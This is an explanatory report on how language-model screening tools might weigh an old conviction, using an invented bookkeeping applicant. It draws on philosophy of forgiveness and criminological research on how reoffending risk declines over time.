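# Forgiveness, time decay and rehabilitation in language models' judgments of past wrongdoing

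## How a language model comes to judge someone's past

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Employers, landlords, lawyers and ordinary users now use these models to judge people, including some who once did something wrong. How much the past wrong counts may depend on how long ago it happened, what date the model treats as today's, whether the person apologised or made amends, and what a court has since done with the record. Criminologists have measured how fast the risk of a new offence falls with time. Many legislatures have set a date after which a record stops counting for most purposes, but a language model has no such date unless someone supplies one.

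In an invented case, Dana stole money from her employer in March 2014, when she was 23. A court convicted her in 2015. She apologised and repaid the money, and a court later sealed the conviction, which closed the record to most people. In December 2026, aged 35 or 36, she applies for a job as a bookkeeper. The elapsed time, meaning the time between the offence and the judgment, is twelve years and nine months. Counted from the conviction, it is between eleven and twelve years. Her application goes into a screening tool that runs on a language model, and the tool has to return a result, such as a yes or no, a score, or a place in a ranking.

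### Where models judge people

Applicant screening is the setting closest to Dana's. As Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, describe it, the software extracts skills and employment histories from applications and assesses them against requirements that a recruiter has approved. The recruiter may keep the final decision, but the tool influences which applications get attention at all. Such tools are already in court. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) notes that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. (The ruling lets the claims proceed. It does not find that they are true.)

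Landlords use language models in a similar way. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) lists screening tenants' messages, summarizing rental applications and housing chatbots among current deployments. A summary that reduces twelve years of an applicant's life to the one line about a theft can harm the applicant even if it makes no recommendation.

When a user types a name and asks who the person is, no job requirement or screening rule limits what is relevant. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026), by the legal scholars and bioethicist Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, describes one possible error, in which "This person said X in 2008" turns into "this person believes X today". The conclusion about the present may be false even though the record of the 2008 statement is still accurate.

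In a newer use, some lawyers rehearse a trial before a panel of simulated jurors to see which arguments work. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tests this practice with a prompt that describes a juror in one part and sets out the case in another. The model returns a verdict with brief reasons. In risk assessment, the model instead forecasts whether a person will offend again. Fenwick and colleagues point out that these forecasts can affect bail, sentencing, parole and supervision in turn, so the same past act can influence each decision.

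### Training, supplied text and instructions

A language model judges someone's past based on what it learned in training, the text it is given, and its deployer's instructions.

Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The weights come to store facts and associations, such as the one between "theft" and "untrustworthy", which researchers call parametric knowledge. How heavily the model tends to count a theft from twelve years ago comes from millions of passages in which people discussed thieves, records and second chances, not from a rule that someone wrote.

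*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of training shaping a forecast. The researchers had a model compare defendants from a sample of 1,003 people facing drug charges, and turned the comparisons into a score for likely reoffending. The score had a correlation of 0.91 with having a prior felony conviction, where 1 would be a perfect match, but its correlation with actual reoffending was −0.02, in effect zero. The model had applied a general link between past record and future crime that did not hold in this sample. However, reoffending is hard to predict by any method, and the data recorded whether a defendant had a prior conviction but not when, so the model could not give less weight to an old one.

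Developers then train the model further to encourage the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models, plays a direct part in that training, though the company acknowledges that the models' behaviour may not always match the document. A written value such as fairness therefore affects how a model judges Dana only through what the model learned from it in training.

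The prompt is the text given to the model. In Dana's case, it might include her application, a background report and perhaps web pages that a search tool has fetched. Her application may be altered before it reaches the model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a hiring system in which a separate program first masks personal information and standardises each résumé. The model can't consider anything missing from the prompt unless it learned it in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely has the user's full situation.

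The text supplied to a model can conflict with its parametric knowledge. Suppose the training data includes a 2015 local newspaper article naming Dana, but the background report shows no conviction because the record was sealed. Research gives no single answer on which source a model would follow. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found nearly the opposite in its simplest condition, where models received a single text and nothing prompted them to recall the competing knowledge. Four of five models followed the text at least 94% of the time, even where their trained knowledge was firm. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that six models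 dropped a trained answer in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

*Task Matters* (2025) partly reconciles these results. In its experiments, a conflict between the prompt and the model's trained knowledge made little difference on tasks that needed little of that knowledge, but did substantial harm on tasks that needed a lot. Checking whether a report lists a conviction needs very little. Estimating whether a person with that history would steal again needs much more, and the age of an offence ought to matter at this step. None of these tests concerned offenders, but if the pattern carries over, trained assumptions would interfere most with the part of the judgment that Dana has most reason to care about. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified a single direction in models' internal activity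 that governs whether they rely on the prompt or on trained knowledge. In laboratory tests, pushing along that direction made models from four families rely more on the prompt. An employer who rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its internal activity.

A language model takes instructions from the company that built it, the business that deploys it and the person using it. OpenAI ranks these instructions in what it calls a chain of command, with a few hard rules that no business or user can override, followed by a larger set of defaults that they can change. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and end users. An employer could write "disregard convictions more than seven years old" into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every application. If the model complied, that line would override whatever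 weight the model had learned to give Dana's theft. Another employer could write "reject anyone with a history of dishonesty", and Dana would not see either instruction.

Where a piece of information sits among these layers can change the output. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models from late 2024. Each model was told something about its user, such as the user's religion or politics, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. It then ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including organ transplants and financial services. The rankings changed with the placement. For example, one model ranked transplant case C above case B when the system prompt identified the user as Black, but reversed that order when the user's message did. These models are now old, and the information concerned the user rather than the person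 being judged, so the study doesn't show what would happen in Dana's case. It is still a reason to ask whether a conviction would carry the same weight in an employer's notes as in the applicant's letter.

Roy and colleagues conclude that tests should cover the whole configured system, including its rules, prompts and answer format, rather than the model alone. They ran four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the résumés affected the choice. The models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions. The experiment varied qualifications, names and order, but did not include criminal records.

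### Forgiveness and its neighbours

A model may give an old theft little weight for reasons that have nothing to do with forgiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, most philosophers hold that a forgiver still judges that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer had no good excuse, but no longer holds it against them. Norlock, in *Forgiveness and Moral Repair*, gives a minimal definition of forgiveness as forswearing, for some motive, the full blame one could otherwise hold.

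- He forgives her if he remembers the theft, still thinks she was to blame, and stops holding it against her.
- He forgets if the whole affair slips his mind. His opinion of what she did has not changed; he has none to consult.
- He excuses her if he learns that a supervisor forced her to take the money with threats. The taking was wrong, but the blame is no longer hers.
- He exonerates her if an audit shows that a colleague took it. There was nothing to forgive, and the record itself needs correcting.
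- Rehabilitation concerns Dana and not his attitude. It can mean that she has changed, as ten years of honest work with a charity's accounts might suggest, or that a court has formally recognised the change.

Software can imitate all five, and each needs different inputs. Deleting the conviction from the prompt imitates forgetting. An output that blames the theft on youth and bad company imitates excusing. An output that takes a sealed conviction to mean that Dana never stole confuses sealing with exoneration, an error that would be in her favour.

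On a common view, only the victim of a wrong can forgive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who announces that she has forgiven the Spanish Inquisitors, though she was not their victim. On that view, neither the firm hiring in 2026 nor its software can forgive a theft from somebody else. Fenwick and colleagues argue that machines need not forgive, so long as designers build systems that can detect when an earlier judgment is no longer justified. For a model, then, "forgiveness" can only describe a pattern in outputs, in which the conviction is in the prompt and the output still attributes the theft to Dana, but the theft no longer counts against her. Whether an old wrong should lose weight in this way is a separate moral question.

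A whole record-keeping system can follow the same pattern. In a permanent reputation every report keeps its effect for good, while in a time-bounded one each report loses its effect gradually or at a fixed date, though the report itself may survive in an archive. Fenwick and colleagues see an opportunity for software here, because a designer can make a stored classification expire unless someone deliberately renews it, but no one can make a human judge stop weighing what she remembers. Expiry works well for a risk score in a database. It is harder to apply to a language model, because training does not leave a separate, dated entry for Dana that could expire.

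### What could change the verdict on Dana

The facts that might move a model's judgment of Dana reach it by different routes, and several may never reach it.

| Fact | Dana's case | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the offence and its link to the job | Theft from an employer; a bookkeeper handles money | Application or background report, read against trained associations |
| Elapsed time | Twelve years and nine months | The date of the offence, plus today's date or the model's guess at it |
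| Age at the offence | 23 | Only if the prompt gives her age or date of birth |
| Apology and repayment | Both | Usually only if Dana mentions them |
| Legal status | Sealed | Absent from a correct report; old web pages may still carry the conviction |
| Conduct since | Work history after 2015 | Résumé and references |
| The employer's rule on old offences | Unknown to Dana | System prompt |
| Form of the answer | Yes or no, score or ranking | Set by the employer or its software supplier |

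A model can get the row on elapsed time wrong because it may assume the present is close to its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. A model that assumes it is 2024 would count about ten years when nearly thirteen have passed.

No result described so far shows how models weigh these facts against each other, but there is good evidence that different models can treat the same material differently. Wu put 500 invented criminal cases to 20 models, each playing twelve jurors, and only three cases produced a unanimous decision. On average, the most common verdict in a case took 64.5% of the votes. Wu designed the cases to be arguable, so ordinary ones would presumably divide the models less. Adding the defendant's own statement lowered the average verdict by 0.55 on a severity scale from 0 to 15 with Gemini 3 Flash and raised it by 0.59 with Qwen3, though it left most individual decisions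 unchanged. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* audited fourteen models released over three years, with 24,024 paired applications for each, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations.

If Dana explains the theft and the repayment in her cover letter, one employer's system might count her candour in her favour, while another's now has in its prompt a sealed conviction it would never otherwise have received. She cannot tell which system she is facing. If a firm replaces its model over a weekend, it may reject her on Monday after accepting someone with the same history the week before. If she asks why she was turned down, the explanation the tool generated may not match what determined the decision. And if many employers rent the same model with similar settings, a single quirk in how it handles old thefts could affect her applications to all of them.

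## Why an old wrong might count for less

Philosophers and lawyers have offered several reasons for giving an old wrong less weight. They differ on how fast the weight should fall and whether it should ever reach zero. These reasons can be compared using a discount curve, which shows how the severity of a judgment changes with time when all else is fixed. Suppose a judge rates a fresh theft at 10 for severity and would never rate it below 2, however old it became. The floor is 2, and the other 8 points are the removable part. If the rating falls to 6 after four years, half of the removable part has gone, so the half-life is four years.

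### The record stops predicting

An employer may care about an old theft only as evidence of what the applicant will do next. In that case, the weight the employer gives the theft should fall as fast as the chance of a new offence does, and level off once the applicant is no more likely to offend than a similar person without a record.

Douglas argues in *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past* that people who offended long ago seldom keep both the disposition and the ability to offend again. When punishment aims to prevent reoffending, a court can therefore infer little about that risk from a distant wrong alone. His main example is a man of 80 who did wrong at 20, so the point applies only loosely to a gap of twelve years. Fenwick and colleagues reject any universal formula for how quickly a past wrong loses relevance, and they allow that information used to protect vulnerable people may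 stay relevant for longer.

This reason doesn't depend on mercy, so an employer who follows it would have to count a theft for life if the data showed that the risk never fell. Work and housing often go with successful reintegration, as Fenwick and colleagues point out, so denying someone both because of a forecast may also help to bring about the offence it predicted.

Dana, who stole at 23 and has not offended since, should be compared with the other applicants for the bookkeeping job. Her theft stays relevant longer for that job than it would if she were applying to be a gardener.

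### The punishment is over

Retributivists hold that a wrongdoer deserves punishment in proportion to the wrong, and no more. If they are right, the passage of time alone doesn't make a wrong count for less. A theft counts in full until the sentence ends and then not at all, whether the sentence took six months or six years. Because its weight drops all at once instead of declining gradually, it has no half-life.

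A philosophy dissertation, *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, applies a version of this idea to blame itself. It argues that blameworthiness can shrink and even end when wrongdoers receive the harm they deserve, and that those who never receive it remain blameworthy after death. Clarke's *Still Guilty* argues instead that anyone who is ever blameworthy for something is always blameworthy for it. Clarke accepts several of his critics' points about remorse, punishment and forgiveness, but finds them compatible with permanent blameworthiness. The two positions need not differ much in practice, because a person might be to blame for a theft until she dies even though nobody has any right to make her suffer further for it.

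The harder problem is that rejecting a job applicant may not be punishment. Fenwick and colleagues concede that some disadvantages after a conviction are not punishment. They add that retributivism limits the severity of punishment but does not, by itself, limit how long other people keep using the record. The drop to zero therefore applies to an employer who turns Dana away because thieves deserve it, but not to one who worries that Dana might steal the cash.

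In practice the two motives are easy to confuse. Fenwick and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in which people's views on punishment depended on how outrageous the act was. Participants, some of them judges, held to those views even when told the punishment would make people less safe. A hiring manager who talks about risk may likewise be reacting to the theft itself. Once Dana has completed whatever sentence the court imposed, that reaction is no reason to reject her, whether she applies the next day or in December 2026.

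### The person has changed

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a wrongdoer may come to deserve less punishment because of how much he has changed. His argument rests on reductionism, his term for the view that a person's identity over time consists in nothing more than physical and psychological continuity. Psychological continuity includes direct connections such as memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. A person can have many or few of these connections to his past self, so he can be strongly or weakly connected to who he was.

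Parfit then claims that a convict who is less closely connected to himself at the time of the crime deserves less punishment, and that if the connections are very weak he may deserve none. His example is a ninety-year-old man who rightly holds the Nobel Peace Prize and confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit compares such a later self to a sane accomplice, whose deserts depend on how deeply he was involved. He accepts that the crime was just as much the convict's own, but thinks the convict can still deserve less punishment, since accomplices can be more or less complicit even though it is equally true of each that he is an accomplice.

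This argument depends on how much a person has changed, and only indirectly on how much time has passed. Parfit mentions a pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis, a change that could cut the psychological connections within a short time, while another person might keep the same character for fifty years. If an evaluator varies only the date of the offence and holds the evidence of change fixed, a model's judgments should be nearly the same. Any effect of the date comes from treating years as a rough sign of changes that nobody has observed. Parfit also thinks that mere loss of memory is not enough, and that on most accounts of desert one would need to know the nature and cause of a change of character.

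Douglas reports an objection by the philosopher Allen Buchanan that readers may go easy on the old man in the Nobel example because his good works have partly made up for the assault. The old man also poses no danger now. Either fact could explain the leniency without weak connections.

Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, support Parfit's conclusion by a different route. They argue that although it will always be true that Dana was blameworthy in 2014, she may not be as blameworthy in 2026, just as a fast swimmer at twenty need not be one at eighty. Anyone who thinks she must be equally blameworthy has to hold that being the same person is enough to keep blameworthiness from diminishing. But on the leading theories of personal identity, someone can remain the same person while losing every distinctive belief, desire and trait. Blameworthiness would then have no connection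 to what the person is like now, which Khoury and Matheson find implausible. Clarke accepts that consequence because he thinks it is enough that Dana is the one who did it.

Dana's theft was less than thirteen years ago, compared with seventy years in the laureate's case, and she presumably remembers it well. On Parfit's account, the passage of time makes the theft count only a little less against her. Ten years of honest work with a charity's accounts would make more difference if they reflect a change in what she wants and values, though a résumé won't show whether they do.

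### What people think when asked

Parfit suggested that his claim was one reason many countries have statutes of limitations, laws that bar prosecution after a fixed period. In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, Mott tested whether ordinary people share the intuition. In the first of five experiments, 275 people recruited online each read one of ten versions of a story. John drives home drunk, weaves across the road and hits nobody. Between one day and thirty years later, depending on the version, a security video identifies him with complete certainty. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was right to arrest and punish him.

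Support for punishment fell as the gap grew, with a standardised coefficient of −0.32. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in answers that the gap accounted for, about a tenth. Participants also rated how connected the later John was to the earlier one, and whether he had a right by then to stop worrying about arrest. Once Mott took these ratings into account, the gap had no significant effect of its own.

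Mott's main interest is connectedness, but the right to stop worrying was a much stronger predictor (−0.68 against 0.19). That result needs some caution, because saying that John has a right to stop worrying about punishment comes close to saying that nobody should punish him. Some participants may also have thought the question was about what the law allows.

In the second experiment, 277 people judged a case in which a friend discovered the drunk driving and criticised John severely. Approval of the criticism also fell with time (−0.27). Friends don't need to worry about decaying evidence or police workloads, so those common justifications for statutes of limitations cannot explain the whole effect.

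The other three experiments kept the time gap constant and changed John. He shoplifts a music player in his first year of college. By graduation he has turned from a punk into a fraternity athlete, or the reverse, or has stayed as he was. Four years later somebody finds out. When John had changed, participants were less willing to criticise him (245 people) or punish him (242 people, and 249 in a repeat). In the repeat, Mott also asked whether John had become a better person. Participants saw only the move from punk to athlete as an improvement. Ratings of connectedness explained the drop in support for punishment, but ratings of improvement did not.

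These results support Parfit's description of how people think, but they do little to show that people are right to think that way. A new haircut and new friends are poor reasons to excuse someone's shoplifting. A language model that learned from such judgments might treat a change of style, as well as real reform, as a reason for leniency.

Mott describes a 2014 study by Tierney and colleagues, in which telling people that a person's defining characteristics change after college made them think they deserved less punishment for their own acts of only a year earlier. Tobia (2015), however, found that people were more willing to call someone the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse. Together with Mott's results, this implies that people would think a reformed offender deserves more punishment than one who had got worse. Mott thinks such a finding would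 be shocking, and suggests that people treat plainly moral change differently from a change of social circle.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* describes growing evidence that people think lasting moral character, more than memory, makes someone the same person. It also reports Starmans and Bloom's (2018) criticism that this research confuses being the same person with being similar. Mott's participants may have meant only that John no longer resembled his younger self.

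Mott's data cannot be used to estimate a half-life or a floor. The groups were small, with about 28 people for each gap in the second experiment. In the first, support for punishment jumped between 21 and 24 years, which Mott attributes to chance. The offences were also minor. John had escaped punishment until the video turned up, while a court convicted Dana the year after her theft. Someone who thinks it is too late to start punishing John might think differently about how long Dana's conviction should count against her.

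### A chance to begin again

A legislature could decide that an old conviction should stop counting after a certain date even if some risk remains. Fenwick and colleagues draw on two philosophers to argue for this, based on what happens to a person whose worst act never stops having consequences.

The first is Hegel, whose *Phenomenology of Spirit* has a scene in which one person has done wrong and another judges. The wrongdoer confesses and hopes that the judge will admit to being fallible too. The judge refuses, which Hegel calls the hard heart. The judge is right that the wrongdoer did the deed, but wrong to treat it as the whole truth about a person. The judge is also a hypocrite, because judging is itself an act done from a limited point of view, and the judge pretends otherwise. Forgiveness comes when the judge drops this pretence. The deed remains a fact about the past, but it no longer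 defines the wrongdoer.

In *On forgiveness*, an extract from *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt starts from the fact that nobody can undo an act. Without forgiveness, she writes, our capacity to act would be "confined to one single deed" from which we could never recover. She contrasts forgiveness with vengeance, which answers one wrong with another and keeps everybody tied to the first. She sees punishment as an alternative to forgiveness, not its opposite, because both try to end something that could otherwise go on forever.

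Fenwick and colleagues think digital records combine the two dangers. A deed that is always easy to look up comes to define the person, and software that relies on it keeps producing consequences. Their remedy includes dates after which institutions could no longer use a record for certain decisions. The weight given to a wrong can then stay level for years and fall to zero on a set day. Neither Hegel's argument nor Arendt's determines which day that should be. If the date comes before the risk has gone, somebody else, perhaps Dana's next employer, bears the remaining risk.

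Fenwick and colleagues acknowledge that extending forgiveness from two people facing each other to a court, a company or a piece of software is a large step. They reply that the state need not feel forgiveness, and that the law already sets aside justified grievances through pardons, amnesties and bankruptcy. They argue that it is enough if an institution can stop identifying people with what they did and end the consequences.

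The reply works better for Arendt than for Hegel. Hegel's judge is at fault partly because the wrongdoer has confessed and the judge claims to be pure. A rule that ends the use of a conviction after seven years covers people who never confessed, and it doesn't require officials to admit any fault of their own. An employer who hesitates to hire a former thief may also be worried about losing money, without claiming to be morally pure. Only Hegel's warning against treating one act as a full description of someone still applies.

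Arendt's text gives more support, with limits. She calls forgiveness "eminently personal" but adds that it need not be private, and she thinks respect, which doesn't require closeness, is enough to prompt it. She finds a trace of forgiveness in the power of heads of state to commute death sentences. But someone using that power decides about a particular person, and Arendt insists that acts of forgiveness are unpredictable, whereas an expiry date is known in advance. Automatic expiry therefore looks less like forgiveness than like punishment as she describes it, a way of ending the matter. The case for expiry is just as strong without the language of forgiveness.

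Arendt also limits forgiveness mostly to what people do without knowing what they do, and excludes "willed evil". Dana knew she was stealing, which might rule out forgiveness for her. But Arendt calls willed evil very rare, so she probably meant something worse than stealing from an employer, though the text isn't clear on this.

The court that sealed Dana's conviction has already set an end point for holding it against her. If the reason to respect that end point is to give her a new beginning, the screening tool should give the theft no weight, without requiring her to prove that she has changed, even if people with her history are still slightly more likely to steal than other applicants.

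### Wrongs that keep their weight

Suppose that Dana had fallen into a coma the day after the theft and woken in December 2026. The same twelve years and nine months would have passed, but she would have repaid nothing, regretted nothing and learned nothing. She does not seem to deserve less blame in this case than on the day she fell ill. Khoury and Matheson describe theories that treat responsibility as a permanent ledger, and the coma case shows why that view is appealing. Even people who reject it can accept that time affects what someone deserves mainly because of what the person does during that time.

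Victims may have claims that no change in the offender can cancel. If Dana had kept the money, her old employer would still have lost it, however much her character had improved. Fenwick and colleagues accept that victims can have a legitimate interest in preserving serious criminal records, and warn against citing forgiveness as a reason for them to keep quiet. But victims do not always want the same thing. In 2015 a German court sentenced Oskar Gröning, who had worked as an SS administrator at Auschwitz, to four years in prison as an accessory to at least 300,000 murders. Douglas notes that not everyone who testified against him approved of the sentence.

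Gröning's crimes were about seventy years old, but few people would discount them as they would a drunken brawl. Parfit says his view allows for this, since statutes of limitations may not cover very serious crimes. One possible reason is that the same proportional discount leaves much more blame when the original wrong was worse. Mott suggests that people may also see murder or terrorism as defining the person who did it, so that later changes in that person count for little. Dana's theft is much less serious than these crimes.

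A politician who once took bribes is asking for power over people who have no practical way to avoid it, so those people have reason to look further back than an employer would. Fenwick and colleagues defend public exposure particularly where powerful people have escaped accountability. A short time limit on exposure would let such people avoid it by waiting. If Dana were running for city treasurer, voters could reasonably want to know about 2014.

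Douglas gives the strongest argument against discounting the old wrongs of people who have never owned up. He accepts Parfit's view that a person's connection to their earlier self weakens, and that their blame for the original wrong weakens with it. But a person who commits a serious wrong normally has a duty to repair it, for example by compensation or apology, and failing to do so is a further wrong. Suppose a man assaults someone at 20 and his duty to repair the assault lasts until he is 40. If he does nothing in those twenty years, his inaction is a second wrong, which he also has a duty to repair. If he ignores this new duty until he is 60, he commits a third. At 80 he may no longer be to blame for the assault, but he is to blame for much more recent failures.

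How much blame this preserves depends on how the rounds add up. Douglas thinks that failing to return a stolen phone is usually less bad than stealing it, so each round may add less blame than the last. But the failure can last for years, with many chances to put things right, and he does not settle which effect is greater. He also admits that courts normally treat a failure to make amends as a reason for a heavier sentence, not as a separate offence. Statutes of limitations reflect a similar concern about people who evade responsibility. According to Mott, almost every American state pauses the limitation period while the defendant is outside the state.

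Dana apologised and repaid the money, so Douglas's argument counts little or not at all against her. It would count heavily against a colleague who took the same sum in the same month, kept the money and told no one. But the colleague was never convicted, so a background report would not show what they did.

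## How quickly a past offence stops predicting a new one

An employer who only wants to know whether Dana is likely to steal again can consult data on reoffending. Criminologists have followed large groups of people for decades after a first arrest or conviction, and they agree that the risk of another falls steeply in the first few years and more slowly after that. They disagree about when the old offence stops predicting a new one, largely because they don't all compare people with records to the same group.

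### The hazard rate

The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance of a new arrest in a given period for someone who has had none so far. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, calculate it for each year t after a first arrest:

h(t) = people with a new arrest in year t ÷ people with no new arrest before year t

Suppose police arrest 1,000 people for the first time. If 200 of them are arrested again in the first year, the hazard for that year is 0.20. Only the other 800 count in the second year, and if 120 of them are arrested again, the hazard is 0.15. If 400 still have no new arrest at the start of the tenth year, and 12 of them are arrested during it, the hazard is 0.03. By the end of that year about 61% of the original group have a second arrest, but an applicant who reached the tenth year without one had a 3% risk for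 that year.

Blumstein and Nakamura cite a study of 962 people convicted of felonies in Essex County, New Jersey, in 1976 and 1977. Half of those arrested again during more than twenty years of follow-up were arrested within 2.2 years. Of those who stayed crime-free for ten years, only 3.3% were convicted again in the next ten.

Blumstein and Nakamura (2012), in *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, suggest that two processes drive the fall in the hazard. People with a strong tendency to offend are soon arrested again, so those who go without a new arrest were lower-risk from the start. Staying out of trouble may also strengthen a person's commitment to doing so. The first process alone would make the hazard fall, even if nobody changed. Ten clean years might therefore show that Dana was never likely to steal again, not that she has reformed. An employer who only wants a forecast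 doesn't need to know which is true, but Parfit's argument about changed selves depends on whether she has changed.

### Low enough compared with whom?

In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), the criminologists Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway asked whether an old arrest still predicts a new offence. They used police records for 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958 to compare those with arrests to those without. After six or seven years, the two groups' risks of a new offence were similar but not equal, according to *Megan Kurlychek*, a summary of the work by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. In *Enduring Risk?* (2007), the same researchers used records of police contact for people born in Racine in 1942, and found little or no distinguishable difference in risk after about seven years.

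A finding of "no distinguishable difference" may only reflect a small sample, because imprecise estimates are harder to tell apart. Blumstein and Nakamura avoid this by requiring the upper end of the hazard's margin of error, not just the estimate, to fall within a set distance of the risk for people never arrested. A smaller sample then makes the wait longer, because it widens the margin of error.

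They also had a larger sample, New York State's records of over 88,000 people whose first adult arrest came in 1980. They looked for new arrests, other than for drunk driving, over the following decades. They first compared people arrested at 16, 18 or 20 with the general population of the same age. The younger people were at their first arrest, the longer their risk of a new arrest took to fall to the general level. It took 4.9, 3.8 and 3.2 years respectively after a burglary arrest, and 8.5, 7.7 and 4.4 years after a robbery arrest.

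The general population is an easy group to match because it includes people with recent arrests. The population curve also counts every arrest, so someone with three arrests in a year counts three times. Where the curves crossed, the yearly chance of arrest was close to 10%. For people who had never been arrested, it was below 3% even at 16, the peak age. After twenty years, the chance for people with an old arrest was very close to that of people never arrested, but still slightly higher.

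An employer who requires an applicant's risk to equal that of people never arrested will therefore never reach a date when the arrest can be disregarded. Blumstein and Nakamura let the employer choose how much extra risk to accept. The table shows the effect of that choice for people first arrested in New York in 1980. The figures for two extra points come from the 2012 report and cover people aged 19 or 20 at first arrest; the others cover those aged 18.

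| Benchmark | After a property arrest | After a violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| General population of the same age | 3.8 years (burglary) | 7.7 years (robbery) |
| Never arrested, plus 5 percentage points a year | 4.8 years | 8.0 years |
| Never arrested, plus 2 percentage points a year | 7.5 years | 11.1 years |
| Never arrested, with nothing added | Not reached in 20 years | Not reached in 20 years |

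A man arrested for burglary at 18 who applies for a job six years later, with no arrest in between, may pass or fail depending on the employer's standard, even though his own risk is the same under each one. He passes if the employer compares him with the general population or accepts five extra points of risk. If the employer accepts only two extra points, he has to wait about another year and a half. If it accepts none, he might still fail at 38.

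The 2012 report repeated the work with people first arrested in 1985 and 1990, and with data from Florida and Illinois. The hazard took 8 to 11 years to fall to 3% for people convicted after a first property arrest at 19 or 20, and 11 to 15 years for those first arrested for violence. Dana was older at her first offence, which usually shortens that time, and she was convicted between 11 and 12 years ago. She has reached or passed even the strict benchmark for property offences.

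A bookkeeper's employer will worry more about theft than about arrests in general. The 2012 report also gives a rough estimate of that risk. Among people convicted after a first property arrest who then went ten years without another, 4.3% of those first arrested at 19 or 20 were next arrested for a property offence, as were 5.7% of those first arrested between 25 and 30. These shares cover the whole remaining follow-up, not a single year. At 23, Dana falls between the two age groups.

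### Resetting the clock

In *Providing Another Chance*, a 2022 report for the American research institute RAND, Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues object to how most background checks measure risk. Courts and prisons assess people at conviction or release, and employers use those assessments years later. Bushway and colleagues argue that a check should estimate a person's risk on the day of the check, taking into account how long the person has since lived in the community without a new conviction. They call this the reset principle.

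The starting point also changes who is in the data. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has found that most people in a group leaving prison are convicted again. RAND counts everyone with a first conviction and estimates that about 75% have no second conviction within ten years. Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *A radical new approach to measuring recidivism risk* explains that a group measured at its latest contact with the justice system includes many people who pass through it often, and who have little in common with someone who has stayed out of it for a decade.

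To test the principle, the RAND team built a model on North Carolina convictions covering more than a million people. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model estimates a person's chance of remaining free of a new conviction for a given time after a background check. After enough years without a new conviction, even people with long records had risks similar to those of the people who had looked safest at the start. The team doesn't propose a single number of years, because employers still have to decide what risk is acceptable for a particular job.

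Bushway had already criticised fixed waiting periods, including those in his own earlier work. In *Redeemed Compared to Whom?*, DeWitt, Bushway and colleagues (2017) imagine two applicants, aged 30 and 40, who each have ten clean years since a conviction. Comparing each with people of the same age holds the older applicant to a stricter standard, because people without records are arrested less at 40 than at 30. An employer who does this may still hire 25-year-olds with no record who are riskier than either applicant. Using data on 139,697 new care workers, the researchers found that many people without records would fail the standards set for people with records. They recommend one threshold for everybody, set so that most people without records would pass.

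The studies also differ on whether the type of offence matters. RAND tells employers that it does not reliably predict future offences, whereas Blumstein and Nakamura found that the risk takes longer to fade after a violent offence. The age of the offence may explain part of this disagreement. In Blumstein and Nakamura's 2012 report, a violent arrest raised the risk of another violent arrest for about ten years, and a property arrest raised the risk of another property arrest for about eight. The type would then matter little for an old offence, as RAND claims, but a good deal for a recent one.

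Researchers also disagree about whether to count arrests or convictions. The RAND team thinks models should use convictions, since an arrest doesn't prove guilt. Blumstein and Nakamura used arrests in 2009 and predicted that the hazard would take longer to fall if the group included only convicted people. Their later figures support this. Across the three states, the average time for the hazard to fall to 3% after a property arrest was 7.3 years for everyone arrested and 9.2 years for those convicted. A seven-year rule could therefore look generous or strict depending on which group its author had in mind. Seven years is a common cut-off in American rules, and Blumstein and Nakamura suspect that people settled on it because five seemed too short and ten too long.

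### What the curves leave out

Arrests depend on the police as well as on offenders. In New York, the hazard for people convicted after a first drug arrest in 1985 rose again after about ten years. The 2012 report suggests this may be because police were arresting more people for marijuana. It also found that Black people's hazard of rearrest was about 1.7 times that of others with the same age group, offence type and sex. The gap narrowed with time, but the data cannot separate differences in conduct from differences in policing. They also omit undetected theft, so Dana's colleague who took the same sum and told no one would count as never arrested.

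New York's records also miss arrests in other states. In two studies of released prisoners, 7% to 10% had an out-of-state arrest, so the true waiting times are probably somewhat longer than published.

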